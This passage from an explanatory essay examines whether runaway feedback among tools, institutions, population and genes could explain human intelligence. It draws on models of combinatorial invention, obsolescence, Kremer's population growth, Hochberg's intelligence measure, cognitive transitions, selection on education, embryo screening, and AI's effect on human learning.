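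*Modeling Discontinuous Cultural Evolution* uses the behavior of random networks to explain why the transition could have been sudden. Adding links at random produces only small clusters at first. Once elements have more than about one link each on average, a single cluster quickly grows to include a large part of the network. This could explain why toolmaking stayed simple for so long and then changed. But nobody can count the ideas in the mind of *Homo erectus*, so the model can't predict when the change should have happened. The change may also have depended on genes, since a larger brain could store more detailed memories with more links between them.

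### Counting combinations

Autocatalytic sets describe which things help to make which. To get a growth rate, Kauffman, Steel and others count combinations. They call their approach the *theory of the adjacent possible*, where the adjacent possible is everything that people could make next from what already exists. If M is the number of kinds of items, the next step brings

M(next) = M + α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + …

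where C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that a given combination of i items yields something useful. The first term after M covers improvements to single items.

If the chance of success falls by the same factor with each extra item, so that αᵢ = αⁱ, the binomial theorem turns the sum into a single expression:

M(next) = M + (1 + α)^M − 1

With α at 0.1, a stock of 10 items gains about 1.6 in one step and a stock of 50 gains about 116. Starting from 10 items, the stock grows like this:

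| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 67 |
| 8 | 666 |
| 9 | more than 10²⁷ |

The slow start lasts longer when success is rarer. Steel and colleagues calculate that with α at 0.01, the explosion takes about 242 steps on average.

The explosion happens even when the size of combinations is limited. When Steel and colleagues allowed at most four items per combination, the stock still reached 5,000 after about 250 steps. They also prove that pairs alone are enough. Growth is then roughly proportional to the square of the stock, which gives a finite-time singularity like the one for p = 2 in the growth laws above. If people can only improve single items, growth is exponential instead.

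The stock of items can still explode when some are lost. Steel and colleagues gave each item a 1 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, and seven of ten runs exploded while three died out. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, found a critical loss rate that separates these two outcomes. In one of their examples, which starts with two items, the critical rate is 0.5 per cent per step. A rate of 0.4 per cent only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 167, while at 1 per cent the stock disappears. Wear and loss create the same kind of threshold in the growth laws above, but here chance can also move a small stock across it.

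Cortês and colleagues also studied a version where improvements to single items are much more common than successful combinations. The stock then grows exponentially before it explodes, and the earlier curve doesn't show that an explosion is coming. This makes the theory hard to refute, since centuries of steady growth would be compatible with a later explosion.

The historical evidence is weak. Steel and colleagues compare their model's curve with world economic output over 2,000 years, which grew slowly until about 1850 and then shot up, but they don't fit the model to these data. They acknowledge that a simpler model could produce the same shape if the rate of invention rose for other reasons, such as mass production and better transport.

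A bigger problem is that someone has to try the combinations. A million goods can form about 500 billion pairs, which a billion people could test in 500 days if each tried one pair a day. Testing every set of three would take them more than 450,000 years. In the equation, the number of useful combinations found keeps rising with the number that exist, however few people are looking. Cortês and colleagues mention a version that limits invention by the number of inventors, but leave it for future work. If each inventor tests a fixed number of combinations a year and the same share succeed, a fixed number of inventors would add items at a constant rate, with no explosion.

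### Innovation against obsolescence

In the combination models, old items disappear at a rate that has nothing to do with how firms or inventors behave. Lee, Kempes and West (2022), in *Idea engines*, instead describe a race between invention and obsolescence. Their model arranges ideas in a line from oldest to newest. Firms, scientists or organisms occupy these ideas, copy the next newer one and sometimes invent a new one at the front. Meanwhile, the oldest idea keeps dropping out of use. The number of ideas in use, L, changes by

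dL/dt = rIn − o

where n is the number of firms at the newest idea, r is the rate at which firms try to move to a newer idea, I is how often they succeed in inventing one, and o is the rate at which old ideas become obsolete. If new firms arrive at rate G and existing ones close at rate d, L settles at approximately

L = GIr / [o(o + d − 2r)]

With one of the settings that Lee and colleagues simulated (G = 4, I = 0.9, r = 0.395 and d = 0.4), this gives:

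| Obsolescence rate | Ideas in use |
|---|---|
| below 0.39 | grows without limit |
| 0.40 | 356 |
| 0.45 | 53 |
| 0.50 | 26 |
| 1.00 | 2 |
| above 1.40 | collapses to one |

The three regimes are runaway, balance and collapse. A small change in the obsolescence rate can greatly change the number of ideas, especially near the boundary with runaway. But "runaway" means something weaker here than in the combination models. Under the same approximation, the stock grows without limit but at a constant rate, 2r − d − o, instead of growing faster and faster, because only firms at the front invent and they spread out as the front advances.

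Lee and colleagues compared the model with data on firms' productivity, coronavirus variants, and citations of papers and patents. The model reproduces how the number of firms, variants or citations rises with distance from the newest ideas. This supports its description of the front well for systems where invention and obsolescence are roughly balanced. The comparison doesn't test whether a real economy has ever been in the runaway regime.

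Edward Lee and Ernesto Ortega-Díaz later changed the shape of the network. Species evolve along branches that rarely rejoin, while inventors can reach the same technology by several routes. Complexity Science Hub's *A ‘Speed Limit’ for Innovation* (2025) summarises their finding that more connections between ideas speed up discovery but also narrow the conditions under which the system is stable and make collapse more likely. In the equation of Kauffman and his colleagues, by contrast, more successful combinations always mean more growth. The results differ because obsolescence spreads differently in the two models, and its spread is hard to measure.

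The question is hard to answer partly because researchers don't agree on what to count. In *Synthesis of innovation and obsolescence*, Lee, Kempes and colleagues (2025) note that neither innovation nor obsolescence has an agreed definition. Nails are everywhere but may contribute almost nothing to new inventions, so by some definitions they are obsolete. They also list evidence that economic productivity and scientific progress have slowed. If that evidence is right, it counts against the idea that the combinatorial explosion is already under way, although a slowdown can be temporary.

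### Rules and canals

Some of the most important things people build are rules. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes institutions as culturally inherited rules about what people should do in different situations, and the social processes that produce those rules. A rule about who repairs a canal can outlast everyone who agreed to it, and it changes what the next generation can build.

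Ellis (2024), in *The Anthropocene condition*, argues that institutions and food production drive each other in a process he calls *runaway sociocultural niche construction*. Farming produces a surplus, which supports craftspeople, soldiers, priests and rulers who grow no food themselves. They demand more food and help to organise its production, so farmers work the land more intensively and the surplus grows. This cycle can continue without any genetic change. According to *Evolving the Anthropocene* (Ellis, Magliocca and colleagues, 2017), hunting and gathering could feed at most a dozen people per square kilometre even in the best places, while intensive farming can feed thousands.

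Irrigation shows how a rule can affect the loop gain. Suppose a village has 100 farmers, who each owe ten days of canal work a year. Clearing silt takes 500 days a year, and 100 days of digging bring water to enough new land for one more farmer. Without enforcement, half of the farmers stay home. The other half work 500 days, which is just enough to clear the silt, and the village doesn't grow. Now suppose the farmers agree to spend one of their ten days on patrol, and anyone who shirks loses their water. Everyone works, so after 100 days of patrols and 500 days of clearing silt, 400 days are left for digging. The village gains four farmers, and each of them adds ten days of work the next year.

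If nothing else changes, the village grows by 4 per cent a year. But longer canals may collect more silt per farmer, and growth stops once each farmer has to spend nine days clearing it.

Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann modelled this kind of feedback in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation* (2013). Their simulated people live in separate patches and can either join an institution or live outside it. Members decide together how much of their shared contributions to spend on punishing those who don't contribute. The rest goes into technology, such as irrigation, that lets the patch support more people. Under some conditions, institutions that keep people cooperating spread, and small groups grow into large ones. The model assumes a fixed cost of agreeing on rules. *Playing the political game* replaces that cost with the time needed to reach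 consensus and lets differences in influence evolve, so the same feedback can lead to either equal or hierarchical groups.

Ellis and Powers disagree about what drives the process. Ellis relies on selection between groups, in which societies with better practices replace or absorb others. In Powers and Lehmann's model, people create rules that make cooperation worthwhile for each of them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* suggests that this explanation could avoid some weaknesses of group selection, since the evidence for mechanisms that keep groups different enough for selection to work is far from conclusive. Which mechanism is at work affects the speed of the feedback, because a village can change a rule in one meeting, while selection between villages happens only when some of them fail.

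The archaeological record can't yet show whether large societies or intensive farming came first. The two appear together in many places, and Ellis and colleagues argue that each caused the other. But they acknowledge that the same data could fit causation in only one direction, and they propose simulations that vary population size and social organisation separately.

Ellis also uses the word "runaway" more broadly than the evidence allows. One of his examples is dairying and lactase persistence, but the evidence that the gene increased dairying is weak. Another is foragers who use up their preferred prey and learn to hunt a wider range of animals. This is a better example of feedback without genetic change, but the feedback could stop once they reached a diet they could sustain. Ellis describes runaway sociocultural niche construction as neither inevitable nor bound to go in one direction.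 Some cereal-growing societies, for instance, never developed much hierarchy.

### Do more people mean faster invention?

The economist Michael Kremer made the number of inventors part of the feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of a useful invention and that everyone can use it afterwards. Technology A then grows at a rate proportional to the population N:

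(1/A) dA/dt = gN

where g is the rate of invention per person. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology doesn't make people richer for long. It lets them have more surviving children until income falls back to subsistence. Population therefore rises along with technology, so its own growth rate is also proportional to its size:

dN/dt = kN²

This has the same form as the growth law with p = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. People are both the inventors and the product of earlier inventions, and the loop can continue without genetic change.

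The model can be checked roughly by choosing k to match 1960, when the population was 3 billion and growing by about 2 per cent a year. Standard population estimates then give:

| Date | Population | Predicted growth per year | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2% (matched) | 2% |
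| Today | about 8 billion | over 5% | under 1% |

Up to 1960, the fit is impressive for an equation with one adjustable number. The predictions stay within a factor of two while the population grows more than 700-fold. But ancient population figures are rough guesses, and averaging over long periods hides times when the equation failed, such as about AD 200 to 600, when the world's population hardly grew. A good fit also can't show that more people caused more invention. Some of the work that Ellis and colleagues discuss suggests that population pressure made farmers adopt methods they already knew, in which case food production could rise without any new ideas.

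Kremer therefore looked for a separate test. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations, and the larger ones should have invented more. By around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. This comparison is better evidence than the curve because it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient growth rates. But it includes only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

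Taken literally, dN/dt = kN² predicts an infinite population at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a very similar equation to population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as birth rates fell. People in richer countries now tend to have fewer children, so one link in Kremer's loop has weakened and in many places reversed. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth eventually falls as incomes rise.

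Technology kept improving when population growth slowed, because the number of inventors also depends on the share of people who get an education and work in research. That share can't exceed 100%, so if the population stops growing, the number of inventors must eventually stop growing too, unless machines begin to invent.

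## When would such feedback count as a transition in intelligence?

A population can have a thousand times as many kinds of tools as its ancestors did without anyone in it being more intelligent. We need a way to measure intelligence before we can claim that feedback raised it, and a reason other than the size of the rise to call it a transition. Hochberg proposed a measure in his 2024 paper but wrote less about what makes a transition, which other researchers have debated for three decades.

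### Intelligence relative to difficulty

Hochberg defines intelligence as reducing uncertainty to reach a goal, and divides it into two abilities. *Solving* means dealing with the step at hand, such as choosing one move in chess. *Planning* means breaking a large goal into manageable steps. He argues that solving must have evolved first, because a plan is useless to an animal that can't carry out any of its steps. Other people can supply the planning. In an experiment by John Duncan and colleagues (2017), an examiner split complex problems into parts, and people of different abilities then performed about equally well.

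Performance on a goal combines the two abilities:

I = U(α + βA)

U is the share of the useful information that someone gains, and A is how close their route comes to the best possible one. The weights α and β add up to 1 and determine how much planning matters. Performance can't exceed 1.

Success at an easy goal should count for less than success at a hard one, so Hochberg defines difficulty as

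D = C/Q

where C is the complexity of the goal (the least information needed to achieve it) and Q is the person's expected ability at goals of that kind. His intelligence score is difficulty multiplied by performance relative to ability, or (C/Q) × (I/Q). A proxy, his term for outside support, changes the score to

[C/(hP + Q)] × [I(P)/Q]

P is the amount of support, h is how much each unit of it reduces difficulty, and I(P) is performance with that support. For a goal with a complexity of 10 and a person with an ability of 2, the score could change like this:

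| Support (hP) | Difficulty | Performance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

In the last two rows, the person achieves more than they could alone but scores lower. A proxy raises the score only if it multiplies performance by more than 1 + hP/Q. Since performance can at most double in this example, any support above 2 lowers the score, even if the person does the task perfectly.

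This is reasonable if we want to know how much the person contributed. A teacher gives less credit for long division done on a calculator. But it is a serious flaw in a test for runaway intelligence, because the score also falls when people themselves become more able. If Q rises from 2 to 4 and unaided performance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score drops from 1.25 to 0.56. A species in the middle of a runaway would score lower and lower on its old goals.

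Hochberg also gives a version that replaces the person's own ability with a benchmark for the population. If the benchmark stays at 2, the same improvement raises the score from 1.25 to 2.25. Researchers looking for a runaway would have to use this version and keep the benchmark fixed, because updating it as the population improves would hide the growth again.

His equation for the evolution of an intelligence trait is

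Δx ∝ p × (score of those with the changed trait ÷ average score)

where Δx is the change in the trait's average level and p is how much a task contributes to fitness. Selection is therefore weak if the task rarely comes up or has little effect on survival and reproduction. Culture may create any number of difficult new goals, such as winning at chess, without strengthening selection for the genes that help people reach them.

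Hochberg acknowledges that the equation is only a rough start. If everyone has the same score, the ratio is 1, so the equation still predicts change in a population with no differences for selection to act on. Lande's equations for tails and preferences avoid this problem because they include heritable variation and allow net selection to be zero.

### What the runaway still needs

None of these equations produces a runaway. They take the amount of support, P, as given, and don't specify how proxies accumulate or how using them changes a person's ability. Hochberg leaves the function I(P) undefined and writes that separating the contributions of individuals and proxies will take explicit models. He suggests a runaway partly because AI is developing so quickly, and partly because other researchers had already modelled runaway innovation and described niches as autocatalytic.

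A derivation would need at least three more equations. Two could extend the two-equation model of constructions and ability, with separate terms for genes, learning and proxies that help make other proxies. A modeller could then calculate the loop gain.

The third would describe how the complexity of goals changes. Hochberg's argument depends most on this one, because the demand for intelligence keeps growing only if new goals are hard enough. In the example above, raising hP from 0 to 3 reduces the difficulty of the goal from 5 to 2. People would then need goals with a complexity of 25 instead of 10 to face the same difficulty. If the complexity of new goals grows more slowly than this, tools reduce difficulty faster than new goals raise it, and the demand for greater ability declines. Hochberg predicts that difficulty falls in familiar niches and rises when a system enters new ones, so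 the outcome depends on how often new niches open.

One of his predictions could be tested without these equations. He expects a few people to gain a lot from a proxy such as the internet when it first appears, while most gain little. Later, most people should benefit and a minority should lag behind. But any technology that spreads gradually would produce this pattern, so finding it would not be evidence of feedback.

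### Growth without a transition

Even a proven runaway might not be a transition, because a runaway can enlarge a trait, such as a peacock's tail, without turning it into something new. The modern idea of evolutionary transitions comes mainly from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In 1995 they listed eight, from the first protocells to human societies with language, and speed was not among their criteria.

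The original list of major transitions was based on two criteria, which Saberi (2025) argues in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* should be kept apart. In some transitions, units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as cells did when they formed multicellular bodies. In others, organisms gain a new way to store and pass on information. Human language meets the second criterion but not the first. Saberi would reserve the original list for new kinds of individual and define transitions in cognition separately. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* argues instead for a broader framework that covers changes in biological units at every level.

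Hochberg asks whether the two kinds of transition are connected. Individuals might begin by serving as proxies for each other and end up as a collective that divides mental work among its members. But octopuses and some birds, which he also mentions, are highly intelligent without belonging to any such collective, so a leap in intelligence evidently doesn't require a new kind of individual.

Two groups have proposed criteria specifically for cognition. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, define a cognitive system as one that can learn, and look for qualitative changes in how animals combine, store and use information from their nerves. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, look instead for changes in *computational architecture*, which includes the basic operations a nervous system can perform and the routes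 information takes through it. Each group lists five transitions, and the lists match roughly:

| Architecture (Barron and colleagues) | Example | Learning (Ginsburg and Jablonka) |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: a nerve net with no brain | Hydra | Responding less or more to a repeated stimulus |
| Centralised: signals run mostly one way through a brain | Flatworm | Simple associations |
| Recurrent: later stages feed back to earlier ones | Insect | Open-ended associations |
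| Laminated: many feedback systems work in parallel | Bird | Imagination |
| Reflective: the brain can represent and change its own control of information | Human | Symbols and cultural learning |

In open-ended or "unlimited" associative learning, an animal can connect a new combination of sights and smells with an action, even after a delay, and build further learning on the result. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) treat this ability as a marker of the transition to conscious life. That claim is much more contentious, and Hochberg's hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

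Barron and colleagues object to defining transitions by new abilities. If an ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it. If it was useful only to distant descendants, its later benefits can't explain why it evolved. They suggest that architectures changed mostly because this saved energy, and that new abilities followed. A recurrent network, for example, can use the same cells repeatedly where a one-way network would need extra layers. Just after such a change, an animal might have had no new abilities, although its descendants could evolve abilities that weren't possible before.

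By this standard, ability may rise sharply without a transition, and a transition may take a long time to show in behaviour. Saberi argues that the two accounts can describe the same events, because what animals learn to do also affects which wiring is efficient. That seems right, but the energy explanation is still speculative. Brains don't fossilise, so Barron and colleagues present it as a way the changes could have happened.

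Researchers can test a proposed transition by checking whether the new architecture makes a difference. Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, trained artificial neural networks of comparable size on made-up grammars. Recurrent networks handled the most complex grammars much better than one-way networks, though they were harder to train. Laminated networks did no better than the others. Grammar learning is only one kind of task, so this result doesn't rule out a transition to laminated brains.

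Hochberg bases his own criterion on the intelligence niche. Ecologists distinguish a species' *fundamental niche*, the conditions in which it could live, from its *realised niche*, the conditions in which it actually lives. Hochberg suggests that a proxy can help a system reach more of the goals already possible for it, or can open up new niches, and that new niches might bring about a transition. Used alone, this criterion would count too many changes as transitions, because even minor ones create new goals. The car, for example, created the goal of passing a driving test. Barron and colleagues' criterion is stricter because it requires a transition to make many later abilities possible.

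Some constructions might still qualify. Barron and colleagues note that language lets people instruct each other, so a group can carry out a task too complex for any one member. They apply their idea to nervous systems but think it could extend to other systems that process information. Writing, for example, changed how information moves between people and what they could later learn or build, with no genetic change. To argue for a transition, Hochberg would have to show that feedback produced this kind of change, not only more tools or larger brains.

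Another sign of a transition is that it is hard to reverse. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that our ancestors' knowledge eventually became too much for any individual to master, which made specialists permanently dependent on one another. That dependence may not be permanent, however. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a study by Ben-Oren and colleagues in which specialisation increased what a population knew but could make it more vulnerable to a crash in numbers. For example, a group may lose the skill of making pots if its only potter dies.

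### Do human minds differ in degree or in kind?

Hochberg offers runaway feedback as an explanation for the "discontinuity" between human intelligence and that of other organisms. Some researchers deny that this discontinuity exists. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree and not of kind.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that many animals recognise relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. To see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, one has to ignore what the objects look like and compare their roles. Penn and colleagues traced human abilities in language, causal reasoning and understanding other minds to this capacity.

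The dispute depends partly on how to interpret one test. An animal sees a pair of identical objects and has to choose another identical pair, made of different objects, over a mismatched pair. Some chimpanzees and baboons have passed versions of it. Penn and colleagues replied that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks, without comparing relations. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows trained only to match individual items passed the test. The result makes the ability look more widespread, but it doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation.

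Of the many replies published alongside the 2008 paper, Gary Lupyan's is the most relevant to runaway feedback. He asked whether external symbols create the discontinuity. Chimpanzees that have learned plastic tokens for "same" and "different" tend to do better at matching relations than those that haven't. If the tokens cause this improvement, part of the gap comes from what humans have built. Penn and colleagues doubted that language could explain the whole gap, because people who lose almost all language through brain damage can still reason about causes. But those people had used language for decades before the damage, so their reasoning may still depend on what they learned through language.

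Comparisons with young children also suggest that culture accounts for much of the gap. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The two groups performed about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better at learning from others and communicating. The testers were human, which may have given the children an advantage. Still, if the two groups are about equally good at physical problems, much of the adult difference must develop later.

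Lotem and Halpern (2025) argue in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* that differences of degree could explain even the apparent gap between humans and other animals in learning sequences. Animals join elements of experience into larger chunks, and natural selection adjusts how readily they do so to suit the way they live. If different settings of this mechanism explain the gap, no new architecture would be necessary. A small difference in learning could still have large effects once culture began to accumulate.

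Hochberg's framework fits a difference in degree between humans and other animals better than a difference in kind. His table of abilities includes none that only humans have. He assigns abstraction, creativity and planning to humans, but he also assigns each of these, with some uncertainty, to other vertebrates and a few other animals.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans also looks wider because the species in between have died out. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, people might see a series of smaller steps. The two could therefore differ enormously without any sudden jump in our ancestry.

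If humans differ from other animals in degree, the hypothesis has to explain only the size of the difference, and amplification with a loop gain below one might be enough. If they differ in kind, feedback would have to not only speed up growth but also push our ancestors across some threshold, such as the point in Gabora and Steel's account where separate ideas link up into one network. Either version needs evidence about what changed in the mind, which brain sizes and tool counts can't provide.

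### Is culture overtaking genes?

Waring and Wood (2021) argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* that humans are going through a transition in inheritance, from genes to culture. They think this also brings a transition in individuality, from the single organism to the cultural group.

They first argue that culture can change faster than genes. People take two or three decades to pass on their genes but can pass on an idea within seconds of learning it. They can also choose whom to copy and design improvements deliberately. Culture differs more between groups than genes do, partly because people conform to their neighbours and mark who belongs, so groups with effective practices can spread at the expense of others. Solving a problem through culture also weakens the selection that would have produced a genetic solution.

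Waring and Wood don't think culture always led. They describe early stone tools as unchanged for nearly two million years, and consider this strong evidence that genes once limited culture. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because hand-axes appeared during that time, and poor teaching or small populations could also have slowed progress.

They developed the theory further in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (BioScience, 2025). According to Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution*, they argue that survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and public health than on a person's intelligence or genes, and that people could eventually form societal "superorganisms". They also propose ways to measure the shift through its effects on human traits and fitness.

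Measurements based only on differences between people are easy to misread, because they can make culture seem less important just as everyone comes to depend on it. Suppose one city has sewers and another doesn't, and cholera is common only in the second. Culture then explains much of the difference in survival between their residents. If the second city builds sewers too, that difference disappears and the remaining differences may be mostly genetic, although everyone now depends on sewers.

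Several biologists doubt that humans are becoming group organisms. Waring and Wood cite Stephen Stearns, who points out that migration keeps groups genetically similar and trade makes them interdependent. They also cite Szathmáry, who considers human groups too short-lived for a purely biological transition. Selin Kesebir adds that one person can belong to many groups at once. The first two objections are weaker against a cultural transition, since a migrant keeps her genes but can adopt a new language and new laws. Kesebir's is harder to answer because, unlike a cell, which belongs to one body, an engineer can belong to a nation, a church and a company whose interests conflict, and none of them controls whether she has children.

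In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, Lisi Krall objects that culture may be the wrong explanation. She compares grain farming by humans with fungus farming by ants and termites and asks whether agriculture is a distinct economic transition. Insects became interdependent farmers without anything like human culture, so how a society produces its food may matter as much as how its members inherit information.

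The ancient DNA from West Eurasia also complicates the claim that culture bypasses genes, since new ways of living after farming began seem to have increased some kinds of genetic change. Medicine may have recently started to reverse this.

Even if Waring and Wood are right about inheritance, individuals haven't necessarily become more intelligent. A country can eliminate smallpox even though no citizen could do it alone, and most citizens don't need to know how a vaccine works. In Hochberg's terms, the country's ability has increased, while the goals facing each citizen may have become easier.

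## Is AI changing human evolution or human abilities?

AI can be part of a feedback loop with people only if it changes their genes or their abilities. Genes change too slowly for AI to have had a measurable effect on them yet. Abilities can change within an hour, and several experiments have measured people's abilities after they used AI.

### How fast selection works

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the *breeder's equation*:

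R = h²S

S is the *selection differential*, the difference between the average value of a trait among parents, weighted by how many children each has, and the average in the whole population. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the change in the population's average over one generation.

Suppose a new technology leads people with more of some trait to have slightly more children. If the selection differential (S) is 0.05 standard deviations and heritability is 0.4, the trait's average moves by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation takes 50 generations, or about 1,400 years. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about a seventh of a generation ago.

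*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) measured a change of roughly this size in Iceland. The researchers gave each person a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of many gene variants on how long people stay in education. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or nearly 0.03 per generation.

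The score explains less than 4 per cent of the variation in education, so the full genetic effect could be falling faster than the score. If genes explain 30 per cent of the variation, Kong and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.028 standard deviations per decade, or about 0.3 IQ points. The estimate assumes that the variants missing from the score affect fertility and IQ in the same way as those in it.

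The whole difference in family size comes from early births. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger, the score no longer predicted how many children people had. They also found that men with higher scores had fewer children, but men with more schooling did not. Applying the breeder's equation to men's schooling would therefore have missed the decline. The equation works only if the trait itself affects fertility, rather than something correlated with it.

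*When genes and environment disagree* (Courtiol, Tropf and Mills, 2016) discusses a similar result by Jonathan Beauchamp. He estimated that selection was lowering schooling by about a month and a half per generation among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The pattern varies by place and sex. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education itself ran in opposite directions in men and women, as earlier studies had found in the Nordic countries.

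AI did not cause this, since most of these people had their children long before chatbots existed. But the results show that selection in a rich, technologically advanced society can work against genetic variants associated with education. Kong and colleagues stress that a different social environment could change the strength of this selection or reverse it.

Learning and living conditions have had a much larger effect than genetic change. IQ scores rose by about three points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as the genetic decline that Kong and colleagues extrapolate. Scores have since fallen in some countries. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers, so genetic change in the population can't be the main reason for either.

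### What AI might select for

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, published a paper in 2024 on how AI might affect natural selection. In *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, his own summary in Live Science, he says there is a very strong possibility that he is wrong. His ideas are conjectures, and he has no data on people whose fertility AI has changed.

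Brooks uses dogs as an example of accidental selection. About 30,000 years ago, some wolves began to live near people, who chased away or killed the more reactive ones. This removed genes for fear and aggression, although nobody was trying to breed a pet. Brooks thinks AI could change people in a similarly unplanned way.

He suggests that if AI remembers things for us, selection might favour smaller brains because they make birth safer. He presents this as continuing a recent decrease in brain size, but the evidence for that decrease is weak. Caesarean sections have also made large heads less dangerous, so smaller brains may have less of an advantage than they once did.

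Brooks also compares social media to a helpful partner that becomes a parasite. It began as a way to keep in touch, but now takes time that many people need for sleep and company. If social media affects who has children, people might evolve more resistance to it. *Artificial intimacy*, his term for technology that imitates friends and lovers, could make our descendants either warier of people they meet through a screen or more content without human company.

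The breeder's equation implies that even a drastic effect would work slowly. Suppose the tenth of people most attracted to artificial partners had half as many children as everyone else. The selection differential, S, would be about −0.09, and with a heritability of 0.4 the average attraction would fall by about 0.037 standard deviations per generation. A fall of one standard deviation would take about 750 years. The artificial partners would have changed many times by then, and selection might have changed direction with them.

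AI could also affect selection by changing when people have children, even if it doesn't change whom they love. In Iceland, the effect depended on births to very young parents. If AI led people to spend longer in education, or made it harder for young people to find work and start a family, it could alter selection on the same variants, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo screening could change genes much faster. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have a company calculate a polygenic score for each embryo and then choose the one with the highest score. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

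gain = 15 × E × √(R²/2)

Here R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. E is how far above average the best of several random draws usually lies, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by two because one couple's embryos have only about half the genetic variation of the population.

Choosing among five embryos with a score that explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ would gain about 2.8 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated about 2.5 points for the scores available at the time. Ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent would give about five points. The real gain would often be smaller because the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. Scores also predict differences between families partly because parents with certain genes provide certain kinds of home, which doesn't help anyone choose between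 embryos from the same parents.

If 2 per cent of all babies came from embryos chosen this way, with a gain of five points each, the population's average would rise by only 0.1 points. If every baby did, the average would rise by five points, or a third of a standard deviation, in one generation. Even then, each cycle of the genetic feedback loop would take decades, because the children would have to grow up before they could improve the technology.

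By 2025, companies in the United States, including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were openly selling predictions of embryos' intelligence. Clinics in Britain are not allowed to choose embryos on this basis. As of 2026, children born after such screening are too young to show whether the predictions hold for adults.

### Learning from machines

The learning loop can run within a single generation. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean culture that machines generate or help to spread. They argue that AI affects all three parts of cultural evolution: the variety of ideas, how ideas pass between people, and which ones people keep. An image generator can combine an armchair with an avocado, a chatbot can explain what people have written in books, and a recommender system can determine which song someone hears next. The printing press mainly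 changed how ideas spread, while people still wrote the books and chose what to read.

Their best evidence that AI can improve human ability comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By the program's estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its most famous move. The quality of professional players' moves, as judged by a later program, had barely changed since 1950 but rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves, but they also developed moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier players. Professionals compete without AI, so this was a gain in their own ability.

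*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested whether such a gain could last in groups of people who learn from one another. Strategies that a machine had discovered spread and persisted when they were hard for people to find, easy enough to learn and clearly better than the alternatives. Many machine discoveries will not meet all these conditions. People can still use an answer that nobody understands, but it won't make them better at solving the next problem.

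Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could make the transmission of written knowledge more accurate. But in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, accurate copying was so important because it put knowledge into the learner's head. A chatbot that always answers correctly preserves knowledge, but its users may not learn it.

Recommender systems raise a different problem because they influence whom people learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the question of how much cultural diversity platforms sacrifice to keep users engaged. A system that promotes whatever holds people's attention could spread useful skills, but only those that are also entertaining.

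### Better work with AI, and ability without it

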